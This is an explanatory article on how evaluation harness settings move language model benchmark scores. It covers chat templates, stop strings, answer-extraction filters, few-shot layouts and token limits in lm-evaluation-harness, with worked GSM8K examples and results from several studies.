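# How evaluation harness settings change language model benchmark scores: chat templates, stopping rules, generation settings and media inputs

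## How an evaluation harness turns a model into a score

An evaluation harness is software that gives a language model the questions in a benchmark and turns the model's output into a score. A benchmark here is a set of questions with known answers and a rule for marking the model's responses. The best-known open harness is lm-evaluation-harness (lm-eval), which the non-profit research group EleutherAI maintains. A leaderboard score depends on the harness as well as the model and the questions, because the harness wraps each question in a prompt, determines when the model stops writing, and picks an answer out of the output. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, found that a single choice of this kind could move a model's score by more than 80 percentage points.

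Programmers also use "harness" for the program that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, carrying out its commands and feeding back the results. "Agent scaffold" is a less confusing name for this program. A coding benchmark may well use both, with the scaffold letting the model open files and run programs while the evaluation harness hands out the tasks and marks the results. A better scaffold can let the model do more, whereas a different evaluation harness changes only how the tasks are presented and marked.

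### What the model supplies

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs only a probability for each token in its vocabulary being the next one. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability should be on "Paris". To generate a sentence, the program running the model picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Always picking the most probable token is called greedy decoding. The loop ends when the model produces a special end token or an outside rule stops it.

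So the model doesn't hand over an answer as such, and somebody has to decide how to get one from the probabilities. The obvious way is to let the loop run and read the text. The other way involves no writing at all: the harness attaches a candidate answer to the question and looks up how probable the model found it. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, write this out for a question x and an answer y consisting of the tokens y₀, y₁, y₂ and so on:

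log P(y | x) = log p(y₀ | x) + log p(y₁ | x, y₀) + log p(y₂ | x, y₀, y₁) + …

Each term is the log-probability of one answer token, given the question and the answer tokens before it. The model can compute every term in one pass because it predicts the next token at every position of its input at once. For a multiple-choice question, the harness can compute this sum for each option and choose the option with the largest sum.

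Models respond differently to a question given on its own. A base model is trained only to continue text, so it may follow an exam question with another exam question. Evaluators address this with few-shot examples, which are solved questions placed before the test question so that the likely continuation is an answer in the same style. An instruction-tuned model is further trained to answer requests in a conversation, and is normally meant to receive input in the message format that its chat template produces. As Biderman and colleagues point out, many prominent benchmarks predate both few-shot prompting and chat models. Harness developers have therefore had to work out for themselves how to present these benchmarks' questions to newer models.

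### The design of lm-evaluation-harness

Biderman and colleagues, who develop lm-eval, compare what happens to a benchmark to a game of telephone. Researchers publish the questions, other teams rewrite the evaluation code to fit their own models, and details get lost. They cite a comparison of three implementations of MMLU, a large multiple-choice knowledge test, in which the scores differed widely and even the ranking of the models changed. They also describe a deeper difficulty, which they call the Key Problem. People can phrase one correct answer in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two phrasings mean the same thing are language models, which are also what is being tested. Much of what a harness does is work around this problem, either by restricting the possible answers in advance or by cleaning up the response until a simple string comparison is enough.

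With lm-eval, evaluators can share one implementation of a benchmark. Its developers call it an orchestration library, meaning that it should run any benchmark on any model and that they take no position on which benchmarks matter. But they do choose a default setup for each one. If the people who train models agree on a procedure, the developers use that. Otherwise they use the benchmark's official code. Their reasons are mostly practical. Trainers are hard to persuade, and outsiders, who often can't run the trainers' models, can get comparable numbers only by copying the trainers' procedure. This gives the laboratories whose models are being tested a large say in how the test works.

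*Concepts & Architecture*, a page of LM Evaluation Harness' documentation, describes the steps of a run. A run starts from a task file, a short configuration file that names the dataset and contains a template for turning each row into a prompt, a pointer to the correct answer and the scoring rules. The harness builds one or more requests from each row and passes them to a backend, the component that runs the model, either on local hardware or through a company's online interface.

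Requests come in two main types. A `loglikelihood` request returns the log-probability of a given continuation, as in the formula above, and a multiple-choice task sends one for each option. A `generate_until` request returns text that the model writes until it reaches a stop condition. A third type, `loglikelihood_rolling`, measures how well the model predicts an entire document. According to LM Evaluation Harness' *Chat Templates*, the likelihood requests don't work with online interfaces that accept only a list of chat messages, so models behind them must be tested with generation.

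The harness then passes the responses through filters, which might extract the number after "The answer is" or remove stray spaces. A metric compares each filtered response with the correct answer and gives it a mark. An aggregation rule, usually the mean, combines the marks into the score, which the harness reports with a standard error.

In the May 2026 release notes for version 0.4.12 of *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2026) list four new backends, including a gateway to more than 100 model providers, and many repairs to existing tasks. The RACE task had been dropping the body of the question from the prompt, and the GPQA task had been corrupting answers that contained brackets. Anyone comparing older and newer scores on these tasks needs to know which version of the harness produced each score. Companies also build on the software. NVIDIA's evaluation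 service, for example, can run lm-eval tasks, as described in the manual page *LM Harness Evaluation Type*.

### One arithmetic question, from dataset row to mark

GSM8K is a collection of school-level word problems, with 1,319 in its test set. In one of them, Jared types 47 words per minute, then 52 after some lessons, and the task is to find the average of his three measurements if he improves by another 5. The third measurement is 57, so the three add up to 156 and their average is 52. The problem's row in the dataset has a question column and an answer column, which holds a short worked solution followed by four hash marks and the final 52.

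The LM Evaluation Harness tutorial *Your First Task* includes a small task file for GSM8K. The table lists the settings that file would apply to Jared's question. Where the file leaves out a setting, the table uses the default from the harness's *Task Configuration Reference*.

| Setting | Value | Effect on the question |
|---|---|---|
| `dataset_path`, `test_split` | `gsm8k`, `test` | selects the row |
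| `doc_to_text` | "Question:", the question, a line break, "Answer:" | builds the prompt |
| `doc_to_target` | the answer column | supplies the text to match |
| `num_fewshot` | 0 (default) | puts no solved examples in front |
| `output_type` | `generate_until` | requests written text |
| `do_sample` | false | makes the decoding greedy |
| `until` | a blank line | ends the response |
| `max_gen_toks` (token limit) | not set | leaves the maximum length to the backend |
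| `repeats` | 1 (default) | asks the question once |
| `filter_list` | not set | passes the raw response on |
| `metric_list` | `exact_match`, mean | marks 1 or 0, then averages |

If the model reasons correctly and finishes with four hash marks and 52, it would almost certainly still get a 0 under this file. The metric is an exact match against the entire worked solution, and no filter extracts the final number from either the model's output or the solution. This is a minor flaw in a tutorial, but a working version of the task needs a filter.

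lm-eval ships two for GSM8K, and *vSkipper* (2026), a paper on making models faster by skipping some of their layers, has a description of both. The strict filter looks for the four hash marks and takes the number after them. The flexible filter takes the last number anywhere in the response. Here both would find 52, the metric would give a 1, and the mean over the test set would rise by 1/1,319, or about 0.08 of a percentage point.

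Small changes to the settings can spoil this. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, has a saved record of the same question from its own harness, lighteval. The prompt has the same layout, but the stop string (a piece of text at which the harness ends the response) is "Question:". The record shows an extracted answer of 34 and a mark of 0. One has to read the response to tell whether the model miscalculated or the extractor picked up the wrong number. *Question about "until token" of huggingface inference method*, a 2024 user post on the company's site, describes a case where a stop string clearly caused the error. The list of stop strings included a bare colon. The model had correctly worked out 57 and was about to add up the three speeds, but the colon it wrote before the sum ended the response, and the question counted as wrong.

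Other harnesses send different prompts. The template in EvalScope, another open evaluation package, adds an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer inside a LaTeX box. Two teams can therefore both report a GSM8K score after asking for the answer in quite different ways.

### The pipeline as a formula

Berriche and colleagues compress the whole procedure into one line:

S = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

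The formula reads from the inside out, with each function applied to the result of the one inside it. D is the dataset, in Jared's case the word problems with their answers. P is the prompt specification, which covers the template, any few-shot examples and the chat formatting. I is inference, in which the model m responds to the prompts under particular rules for choosing tokens and for stopping. E is extraction and scoring, which finds an answer in each response and marks it. A is aggregation, which combines the marks into one number, the score S. The formula shows that the model enters at a single point and that an error at any stage carries through to every later stage.

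Berriche and colleagues break the stages after the dataset into nine settings:

- **P:** the prompt template and the chat formatting
- **I:** the decoding method, the maximum number of new tokens and the stop strings
- **E:** the extraction rule, the scoring rule and the denominator policy (whether unreadable responses count as wrong or drop out of the total)
- **A:** the aggregation rule

Their study, published in September 2026, audits eight cybersecurity benchmarks. These contain 23 tasks and 48,662 questions, on subjects from general security knowledge to rating the severity of a software flaw. The researchers tested ten models: GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, four general models with downloadable weights, and four models specialised for cybersecurity. For each benchmark, they reconstructed the pipeline from the documentation and again from the released code, and noted where the two disagreed.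 Where neither specified a setting, they chose a value and recorded it. Then, wherever they could, they changed one setting, held the others fixed and measured the difference on the same questions.

They also ran all the benchmarks through their own harness with standardised settings. That comparison changes several things at once, so it is better evidence about rankings than about any one cause. In this harness, GPT-5.4 extracts and marks the answers. Because GPT-5.4 is also one of the ten models under test, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 re-mark the other nine models' responses on nearly all the tasks, and the two judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts. Human annotators checked 120 cases picked for their difficulty and found GPT-5.4's verdict correct in 113.

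Some of the audit's numbers are more certain than others. Where the researchers could not isolate a setting, they used what they call a peer gap, the median score of the unaffected models minus the score of the affected one. Part of that gap could be a difference in ability. Several of the largest effects also come from one model out of the ten, so they show how large an effect can be, not how large it usually is. Every benchmark in the audit is about cybersecurity. Berriche and colleagues think that mechanical faults, such as a badly chosen stop string, may well occur in other fields, but they didn't test this.

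### Re-scoring and re-generation

Researchers who have saved a model's responses can change the extraction, scoring or aggregation without running the model again. Berriche and colleagues call this re-scoring. Because the responses stay the same, any difference in the score comes from the changed rule alone, and repeating the process gives the same result. A change to the prompt or the inference settings requires re-generation, which means running the model again, and the measured effect includes everything that is different about the new responses. Re-generation may give different results even with identical settings, and a company can alter a model behind an online interface without changing its name. Comparing written answers with option probabilities also requires new model runs, because saved text doesn't contain the probabilities of options the model never wrote.

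An lm-eval task can score the same batch of responses in several ways by running different sets of filters over it. In an example from LM Evaluation Harness' *Filters*, the model generates 64 solutions to each GSM8K problem. The harness reports three scores: one from the first solution, one from a majority vote over the first eight, and one from a majority vote over all 64.

The choice of filter can reverse a conclusion. *vSkipper* compares a modified model with its base on GSM8K, using both of lm-eval's filters. The modified model scored 5.53 percentage points lower than the base under the flexible filter, but 5.31 points higher under the strict one. It tended to add a line such as "Confidence: 95%" after its answer, so the flexible filter took 95 as the answer. The strict filter could not extract an answer from the base model's output on about a fifth of the questions, because the model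 left out the hash marks or put something like a dollar sign after them. The researchers settled on a combined rule that uses the strict filter where it finds a number and the flexible filter everywhere else.

None of this is possible without the responses, which lm-eval writes to disk if the user sets the `--log_samples` option. In *zip2zip++* (2026), a paper on compressing the tokens a model processes, the uncompressed 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.49 on GSM8K when the last number in each response was taken as its answer. In 275 of the 1,319 responses, the model had answered correctly and then continued with an unrelated new problem, so the last number was no longer its answer to the original question. A better extraction rule raised the score to 0.70. *zip2zip++* had to keep the last-number rule for one set of diagnostic runs because the text of those responses had not been stored.

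## What a chat template does to a test question

The GSM8K prompt described above was plain text, but developers train instruction-tuned models on conversations in which special tokens mark where each message begins and ends. A chat template, shipped with the model, is the rule for inserting those tokens. lm-eval applies the template only if the user sets the `--apply_chat_template` option. When the option is set, the harness also changes the spacing before the answer and the arrangement of any few-shot examples.

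### From messages to tokens

A program that uses a chat model starts with a list of messages. Each message has content and a role: "user" for the person's messages, "assistant" for the model's, and "system" for general instructions, which usually come first. The chat template is a short program that turns this list into a single string, written in Jinja, a language for filling in text templates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on how developers train models after pretraining, explains that the template is stored in the configuration of the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens and gives each one a number. The template goes through the messages in order, usually writing a marker for the role, then the content, then a marker for the end of the turn. Some templates stop with an error if the user and assistant messages don't alternate.

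After that, the conversation is just a sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face stresses in the documentation for its Transformers library. Only the markers show who wrote each part.

The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) explains why Alibaba's Qwen models use special tokens for these markers. An earlier format, which the report traces to Anthropic, put "human" or "assistant" and a colon before each message. A base model learns that pattern easily, but the words are common, and a model might confuse a change of speaker with the same words used in another context. The Qwen team therefore adopted OpenAI's ChatML format, whose markers don't appear in the pretraining text.

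A token list for Llama 3.1 in *two BOS token id is right?*, a discussion that the user hpsun opened on Hugging Face, begins 128000, 128006, 9125, 128007, 271. The first number is the start-of-sequence token, which goes once at the start of the input. The next three are a marker that opens a role label, the word "system" and a marker that closes the label. The last is a blank line. User and assistant turns open the same way, with a different word in place of "system", so each turn takes four tokens to open and one to close.

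Chat templates differ even between models like Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which come from the same Mistral base model. Mistral-7B-Instruct's template encloses each user message in a pair of instruction markers and puts no label before the reply, while Zephyr's labels every speaker. Hugging Face warns that the wrong control tokens would make such models perform drastically worse, but gives no measurements.

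A chat template can end its output with a generation prompt, the tokens that open the assistant's turn so that the model's next token starts a reply. The prompt is optional because developers who format finished conversations for training don't want an empty turn at the end. Templates within a model family can differ in whether they have these tokens. Hugging Face describes Llama as a family without them, for which the option to add them has no effect. That fits Llama 2, but *DUET* (2026), a paper on training models by reinforcement learning, prints the output of the Llama 3.2 template, which opens the assistant's turn with a label.

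### One question in three layouts

Suppose the test question is "What is 6 + 1?" and two solved examples come before it. An evaluator can send all this as raw text, as one user message inside the template, or as a conversation in which each example has its own user and assistant turns. All three layouts use the same words, with a line break between the question and "Answer:". The table lists the words in reading order and shows what comes right before each piece.

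| Next piece of text | Before it, as raw text | Before it, as one user message | Before it, as alternating turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question: What is 2 + 3? Answer: | start token | start token, user label | start token, user label |
| 5 | space | space | end-of-turn marker, assistant label |
| Question: What is 4 + 4? Answer: | blank line | blank line | end-of-turn marker, user label |
| 8 | space | space | end-of-turn marker, assistant label |
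| Question: What is 6 + 1? Answer: | blank line | blank line | end-of-turn marker, user label |
| the model's answer | nothing | end-of-turn marker, assistant label | end-of-turn marker, assistant label |

In Llama 3.1's format, an end-of-turn marker followed by a new label takes 5 tokens. Not counting the start token and any system message, the raw prompt has no wrapping tokens, the single user message has 9 and the alternating layout has 29. Because the prompt is so short, the wrapping makes up a large part of the model's input.

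The solved examples also play a different role in each layout. In raw text, they are a pattern to continue. Inside one user message, they are text the user has pasted in, and the message ends oddly with the word "Answer:". In the alternating layout, 5 and 8 appear as the assistant's earlier replies, which may well push the model towards replying with a bare number again. This would help an answer extractor that looks for a bare number, but it might not help a model that needs to write out its reasoning.

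### What lm-eval changes along with the template

The space before the answer matters most when the harness scores option probabilities. In the raw layout, a space separates "Answer:" from "B". EleutherAI's *LM Base Class*, a documentation page kept with the harness's source code, specifies that such a space belongs to the continuation. The harness therefore measures the probability of " B", with the space included. Many tokenizers have separate tokens for "B" with and without a leading space. Under a chat template, the answer comes directly after the assistant's label, where a reply would not normally begin with a space, so the model has little reason to produce " B" there. When the template is on, LM Evaluation Harness therefore replaces the space, which it calls the target delimiter, with an empty string.

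This rule is sensible, but the harness only adopted it in version 0.4.6. In the release notes for version 0.4.7, Sutawika and colleagues list the delimiter change as a backwards incompatibility that particularly affects multiple-choice tasks. Some individual tasks still had spacing errors after that. For version 0.4.10, they report fixing stray leading spaces in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and a delimiter in a variant of GSM8K for Llama models. Multiple-choice scores reported with "chat template on" can therefore be based on different scored strings, depending on the harness version.

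The few-shot layout has also changed. When Sutawika and colleagues added chat templates to lm-eval in version 0.4.3, they included a separate flag, `--fewshot_as_multiturn`, to control whether each solved example became its own turn. By version 0.4.12, lm-eval was turning this layout on automatically with the chat template. Singh (2026) noticed the change in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, while testing whether compressed models perform like their originals. lm-eval had moved every solved example from the user message into its own turn, although Singh had set no flag for the layout. Singh traced this to three lines of lm-eval's configuration code, which turn the layout on whenever the template is on. In a follow-up test on 200 GSM8K questions, separate turns lowered a small model's score by six percentage points.

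EleutherAI documents this default. Its *CLI Reference* states that the multi-turn flag is "Auto-enabled with --apply_chat_template" and that a user can set it to false. In the harness's Python interface, EleutherAI lists the template as off and the multi-turn layout as on by default. The behaviour will probably stay the same, since EleutherAI's *Migration Guide* for version 0.5 describes the template and layout flags as working as before. But when a paper reports "five-shot, with chat template", readers can't tell which of the two wrapped layouts was used, and the researchers may not know either.

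Some tasks assemble examples with their own code, which can go wrong in ways the general rule doesn't cover. According to Sutawika and colleagues, until version 0.4.12, MMLU-Pro's code put the answers to its solved examples in the user's role when a chat template was on, so the user appeared to both ask and answer the questions.

With the template on, an evaluator can also use the `--system_instruction` option to add a system message, such as one telling the model to pick the correct answer. Some templates don't accept system messages. According to release notes from August 2025 (EleutherAI, 2025), when a run uses vLLM, a program for running models efficiently, the harness now removes the system message if the template raises an error. The run can then finish, but without the evaluator's instruction.

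The remaining addition is a generation prefix, which the harness places after the assistant's label so that the model continues a reply that has already begun. Since version 0.4.8, a task file can set this text with `gen_prefix`, for example to "The answer is: ". The prefix can differ between tasks in the same evaluation. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), for example, describes an evaluation that opened the reply with a reasoning tag on three arithmetic tasks, including GSM8K, but used no prefix on coding tasks.

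A prefix has to leave the assistant's message open, but the usual generation prompt starts a new message, so Transformers returns an error if a program asks for both. Reasoning models write out their working in a separate block before they answer. Hugging Face notes that prefilling the ordinary reply closes the reasoning block before generation starts, so an evaluator who adds "The answer is: " to make extraction easier could stop such a model from reasoning in that block.

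### How the wrapping goes wrong

**Doubled start tokens.** The chat template may write the start-of-sequence token into the text, and the tokenizer may add another when it converts the text to numbers. *duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer*, a post by the user irvingjr on Hugging Face's site, gives code that causes this by rendering the conversation as text and then passing it to the tokenizer with `add_special_tokens=True`. hpsun's discussion shows the result for Llama 3.1, a token list whose first two entries are both 128000. Hugging Face warns that duplicates can hurt performance. It recommends either letting the template function produce the tokens directly or turning off the tokenizer's additions when the text already contains special tokens.

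Software that tries to remove the extra token can still miss it. llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, has a step that deletes duplicates, but it took its setting for adding start tokens from the program's inputs, which could disagree with the chat template. The step could then fail to delete the duplicate, leaving both tokens in the prompt, according to the commit message *common : fix double bos, use common_chat_templates for add_bos and add_eos*. In lm-eval, EleutherAI requires the tokenising method of most built-in backends to handle strings that already contain a start token. Each backend implements that method separately, so a prompt that is correct in one may be wrong in another.

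If the **generation prompt** (the tokens that open the assistant's turn) is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying. This is usually easy to spot in a generated response. It is harder to notice under probability scoring, because the harness still gets a number for every option and picks the largest, even though those numbers measure how likely each letter is straight after the user's message rather than at the start of the assistant's reply.

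A model may ship with one chat template, several named ones or none. lm-eval uses the template the user names, or the default if the user names none. If the tokenizer has no template, lm-eval looks for the generic fallback found in older versions of Transformers and warns that this is "very error-prone", since developers often train their models with a different format. When the evaluator uses a company's chat interface, the company applies the template on its own servers, where the evaluator can't see it.

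A model can have a chat template without having had chat training. The Qwen3 base models in *DUET* ship with one, so an evaluator can wrap a base model's questions in conversation markers and get no warning. A developer can also edit the template without changing the model's weights, so two downloads of the same model may produce different prompts. The harness's method of finding the template can change too. Version 0.4.9 of lm-eval includes a fix to it, according to *Recent Releases of lm-eval*, Ecosyste.ms' copy of the release notes.

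Templates may insert a system message when the evaluator supplies none. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024) prints several examples. The system message in Qwen2.5's template identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud, and as a helpful assistant. Llama 3.1's gives a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 and today's date as 26 July 2024. A fixed date keeps the prompt constant, but a template can instead read the date from the computer's clock, so the same command produces a different prompt on a different day.

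Default system messages can also differ between the models in a comparison. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* evaluated two model families, LLaDA and Dream. Dream's template added a system message telling the model to be a helpful assistant, while LLaDA's added none. Using each family's standard format is reasonable, but it meant that the two families received different text.

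**Thinking mode.** Some models can answer either directly or after reasoning, and the template may control which they do. The Qwen3 template output in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* has an empty pair of thinking tags straight after the assistant's label, so the reasoning block is already closed and the answer comes next. With thinking on, the model would normally write its reasoning first. If the harness measures the probability of "B" at that point, it does so where the model would start reasoning, before it is due to answer. lm-eval used to accept thinking mode for multiple-choice tasks, and the runs failed silently. Version 0.4.12 rejects this combination.

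### One model family with two templates

Using each model's own template can introduce a difference even within a single model family. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 to act as sellers in simulated negotiations. They found that the four sizes ship with two different templates. With thinking mode off, only the 12-billion- and 31-billion-parameter models get an empty thought block at the end of the generation prompt. The generation prompt is 14 tokens long for those two models and 10 for the two smaller ones. Tabacof and Joglekar checked the published files for all four sizes and concluded that an outdated copy did not cause the difference.

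They could have given every model the same template. They decided against it because the smaller models would then have received a prefix absent from their own instruction tuning, which they judged to be a bigger and less predictable change than the four-token difference. Their main comparison was between each trained model and its untrained original, and those two always shared a template. A direct comparison of the sizes is less clean, since it includes whatever effect the extra tokens have. (It also includes a difference in architecture between the smaller and larger pairs, so the template is hardly the only problem.)

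Keeping the model's own template is probably right for most benchmark runs, for the same reason. The evaluator then has to report that choice and publish the resulting prompts, because "the default template" can refer to more than one format even within Gemma 4.

### Checking what the model received

Tabacof and Joglekar also verified every prompt by converting it to tokens and back before they evaluated a model. Users of lm-eval can do something similar. EleutherAI's *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting* recommends the `--write_out` option, which prints the prompts for the first few questions, and `--log_samples` saves all of them to files. Both show the prompt as text, which is enough to find an unwanted date or a solved answer in the wrong turn, but not a second start token added when the software converts the text to tokens.

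A few lines of Python show both forms for a model that runs through the harness's Hugging Face backend:

```python
from lm_eval.models.huggingface import HFLM

lm = HFLM(pretrained="MODEL_NAME")
prompt = "..."  # paste one prompt from the saved samples

ids = lm.tok_encode(prompt)
print(repr(prompt))
print(ids)
print(lm.tokenizer.convert_ids_to_tokens(ids))
```

The first line of output is the exact string, with line breaks and stray spaces visible. The second lists the token IDs, and the third shows the text each ID represents. If the model uses a start token, it should appear once, at the beginning. For most chat models, the list should end with the tokens that open the assistant's turn, followed by any generation prefix or empty thinking block. For a multiple-choice task, the saved sample also contains the continuation whose probability the harness requested, and it's worth checking whether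 that continuation begins with a space.

This test covers only the conversion that the backend performs on the evaluator's computer. An engine such as vLLM may tokenise the string again, so the list to check is the `prompt_token_ids` that the engine returns. A company's chat interface may not return such a list, in which case the evaluator can publish at most the messages sent and the date of the run.

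## How much chat templates move scores, and when to use them

In published tests, turning on a chat template has raised one model's score by 39 percentage points on an instruction-following test and lowered another's by the same amount on maths problems where the model could write only 50 tokens. The effect depends heavily on what the model has to produce and how the harness marks it, so it isn't safe to assume that chat models score better with their template.

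### Large changes behind a steady average

The broadest comparison comes from Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*. They built a benchmark from quiz questions written for people, with 3,300 four-option questions in each of six languages. They ran it in lm-eval 0.4.11 with no solved examples, and the harness took the option with the highest log-probability as the model's answer. They tested 30 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters without a chat template, then retested the 27 that had a template available, this time using it.

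On the French questions, those 27 models averaged 52% both with and without the chat template. But 15 scored higher with the template, 11 scored lower, and 17 moved by at least 5 points. Olmo-3.1-32B rose from 39% to 50%, while Qwen3.5-27B fell from 50% to 35%. Aya-32B had the highest score without templates, and Llama-3.1-70B had the highest with them. On the English questions, Olmo rose 9 points and Qwen fell 13. With 3,300 questions, the 95% confidence intervals extend about 2 points either side, so chance can't account for changes of this size.

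The study's broader findings did not change after the switch. For instance, models still did better on history and geography than on films and music. A template seems much more likely to change the ranking of individual models than a conclusion drawn from all of them together.

Mosolova and Seddah don't investigate why particular models gained or lost. Thinking mode is a plausible cause for the Qwen3.5 models, because version 0.4.11 still accepted it on multiple-choice tasks. The comparison also includes lm-eval's change to the space before the answer. Probability scoring behind a template can give badly wrong results. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an MMLU score of 21% under one such set-up, against 75–77% under three others.

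### Tests on which templates helped

The 39-point gain comes from an early comparison, *Evaluations with Chat Formats* (Furman, Towards Data Science, 2024). It used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing 450 to 500 words or replying only in JSON. All seven chat models scored higher with their templates. Zephyr-7b-beta gained the most but still came last. The confidence intervals were at most ±4.25 points.

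IFEval is a favourable test for chat templates because it consists of requests to an assistant and checks the whole response. A model that treats the prompt as text to continue can easily break an instruction. Furman chose IFEval partly because it suited chat models, and did not expect the result to carry over to every benchmark. The templated runs also added a short system message for the models that accepted one, which may account for some of the difference.

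Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, found large gains from chat templates on a different kind of task. They invented 102 job candidates of known strength across 17 occupations, wrote each candidate's resume in several styles, and had models score every resume separately. Their main measure, validity, is the share of pairs in which the stronger candidate received the higher score. Using the template raised validity from 62.2% to 78.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 32.1% to 55.1% for Llama-3.2-3B, and from 28.7% to 57.6% for Gemma-2-2B.

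The two lowest figures are well below the 50% one might expect from guessing. The validity formula counts a tie as a failure, so a model that gives many resumes the same score can score that low. Perhaps the template helped these models mainly by making them use more of the scoring scale. When only the style of the resumes changed, the template made both Llama models more consistent, but Gemma reversed 45.6% of its decisions with the template and 36.3% without it.

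### Maths with 32,768 tokens and with 50

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compares three prompts on competition maths: a maths instruction inside the chat template, the question alone inside the template, and the question with no template. Models scored best with the maths instruction inside the template and worse without a template, and the drop was clearest for instruction-tuned models. The output limit was 32,768 tokens, which leaves plenty of room for reasoning.

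Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, gave their models 50 tokens. They were studying whether skipping or repeating a model's layers could improve its answers, and they wanted a final answer in a LaTeX box with no working. Their prompt contained one solved example, "What is 1+1?", followed by the real question. They tested six instruction-tuned models with greedy decoding on 200 questions drawn from GSM8K and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Wrapping the prompt in the chat template lowered accuracy for every model. (For three of the six, the templated version also had a system message.)

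A separate test on 10,000 questions used a template that put the solved example in its own user and assistant turns. The table shows accuracy in both tests, with the raw prompt's score first in each pair.

| Model | Raw prompt → template, same prompt text | Raw prompt → template, example in its own turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 22.5% → 7.0% | 19.3% → 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.0% → 20.0% | 22.6% → 21.6% |
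| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0% → 36.5% | 37.0% → 35.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.0% → 33.5% | 33.7% → 30.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.0% → 1.0% | 34.8% → 51.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.5% → 2.5% | 19.2% → 18.8% |

The second test also changed the wording of the instruction and the program that extracted the answer, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the turns. Still, the two largest losses in the first test didn't recur in the second. Llama-3.2-3B lost 18 points in the first test and less than half a point in the second, while Qwen3-32B went from a 39-point loss to a gain of nearly 17.

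### Why the effect changes direction

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that developers do all of a chat model's later training in the template's format. Using the template therefore recreates the conditions under which the model learned to answer requests, and it also brings back the habits the model learned there. For example, *As a Language Model* (2026) describes how adding or removing the template turns a model's habit of talking about itself as an AI on or off.

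Another of these habits is explaining, which helps when the model has room to reason and the harness takes the answer from the end of the output. It lowers scores when the harness is set up for a bare number or letter, because the explanation can use up the token limit before the answer appears.

In one templated prompt, Westerhoff and colleagues told the models to box the answer and give no explanation. Qwen3-8B left out the box in 91% of its responses and scored 5.1%. When they kept the template and the request but started the reply for the model, it stopped leaving out the box and its score rose to 31.6%. Most of the lost points therefore came from the form of the response. The same thing probably happened to Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.2-3B in the 200-question test, where the solved example was part of the user's message instead of a short earlier reply from the assistant.

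A model told to give only the final answer may reason anyway. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) compares step-by-step reasoning with a baseline that uses this instruction. Because models do not always follow it, the researchers add a second baseline, in which they write the opening of the answer themselves and allow at most 16 more tokens.

This explanation fits the maths results well, but it can't account for the trivia scores, since the models wrote nothing on those questions. None of these experiments tests it directly by varying the template and the token limit together.

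### Real turns and pasted history

Evaluators who use the template still have to decide how to present the earlier messages in a conversation. In tests of tool use, a model may have called several tools and received their results before the step being scored. The evaluator can pass each earlier message to the template as its own turn, or paste the entire history into one user message with plain-text speaker labels.

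*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared the two layouts on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a widely used tool-calling benchmark. Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored about 6–8% higher with real turns, averaged over three random seeds. Changing the seed alone moved multi-turn scores by up to about 3%, less than changing the layout did. Keeping the model's earlier reasoning in the history raised scores by another 3–5% for the two Qwen3 models.

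Real turns don't always help. When Singh moved solved GSM8K examples into separate turns, a small model's score fell. The reason may be that a tool-use history is a conversation that really took place, while few-shot examples are only made to look like one, but one small test is too little evidence to be sure.

### Base models and the size of a training gain

Although a base model has had no chat training, whether it does better with plain text or a chat template depends on what its developers put in the pretraining data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested two Qwen2.5-Math base models on five maths benchmarks with greedy decoding. The R1 template in the table describes, in plain text, a conversation in which the assistant thinks before it answers. The Qwen template uses special tokens and a system message asking for step-by-step reasoning and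 a boxed answer.

| Prompt | Average, 1.5B model | Average, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Four solved examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| Question alone | 33.1% | 38.2% |

Both models scored highest with the bare question, even though it contained no instruction to reason or to box the answer. The researchers suspect that Alibaba pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make a bare question resemble the training data. On 500 maths questions, by contrast, Llama and DeepSeek base models were more likely to answer the question, rather than continue it, with the R1 template.

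*How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) reaches a different result with one of the same models. It tests the base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a multilingual version of MATH500, using two Qwen templates and no template. The template from Qwen's instruction-tuned models gave the best overall accuracy and kept the models most consistently in the language of the question. Either the languages or the choice of template could explain the disagreement, but omitting the template is not a reliable rule for Qwen base models.

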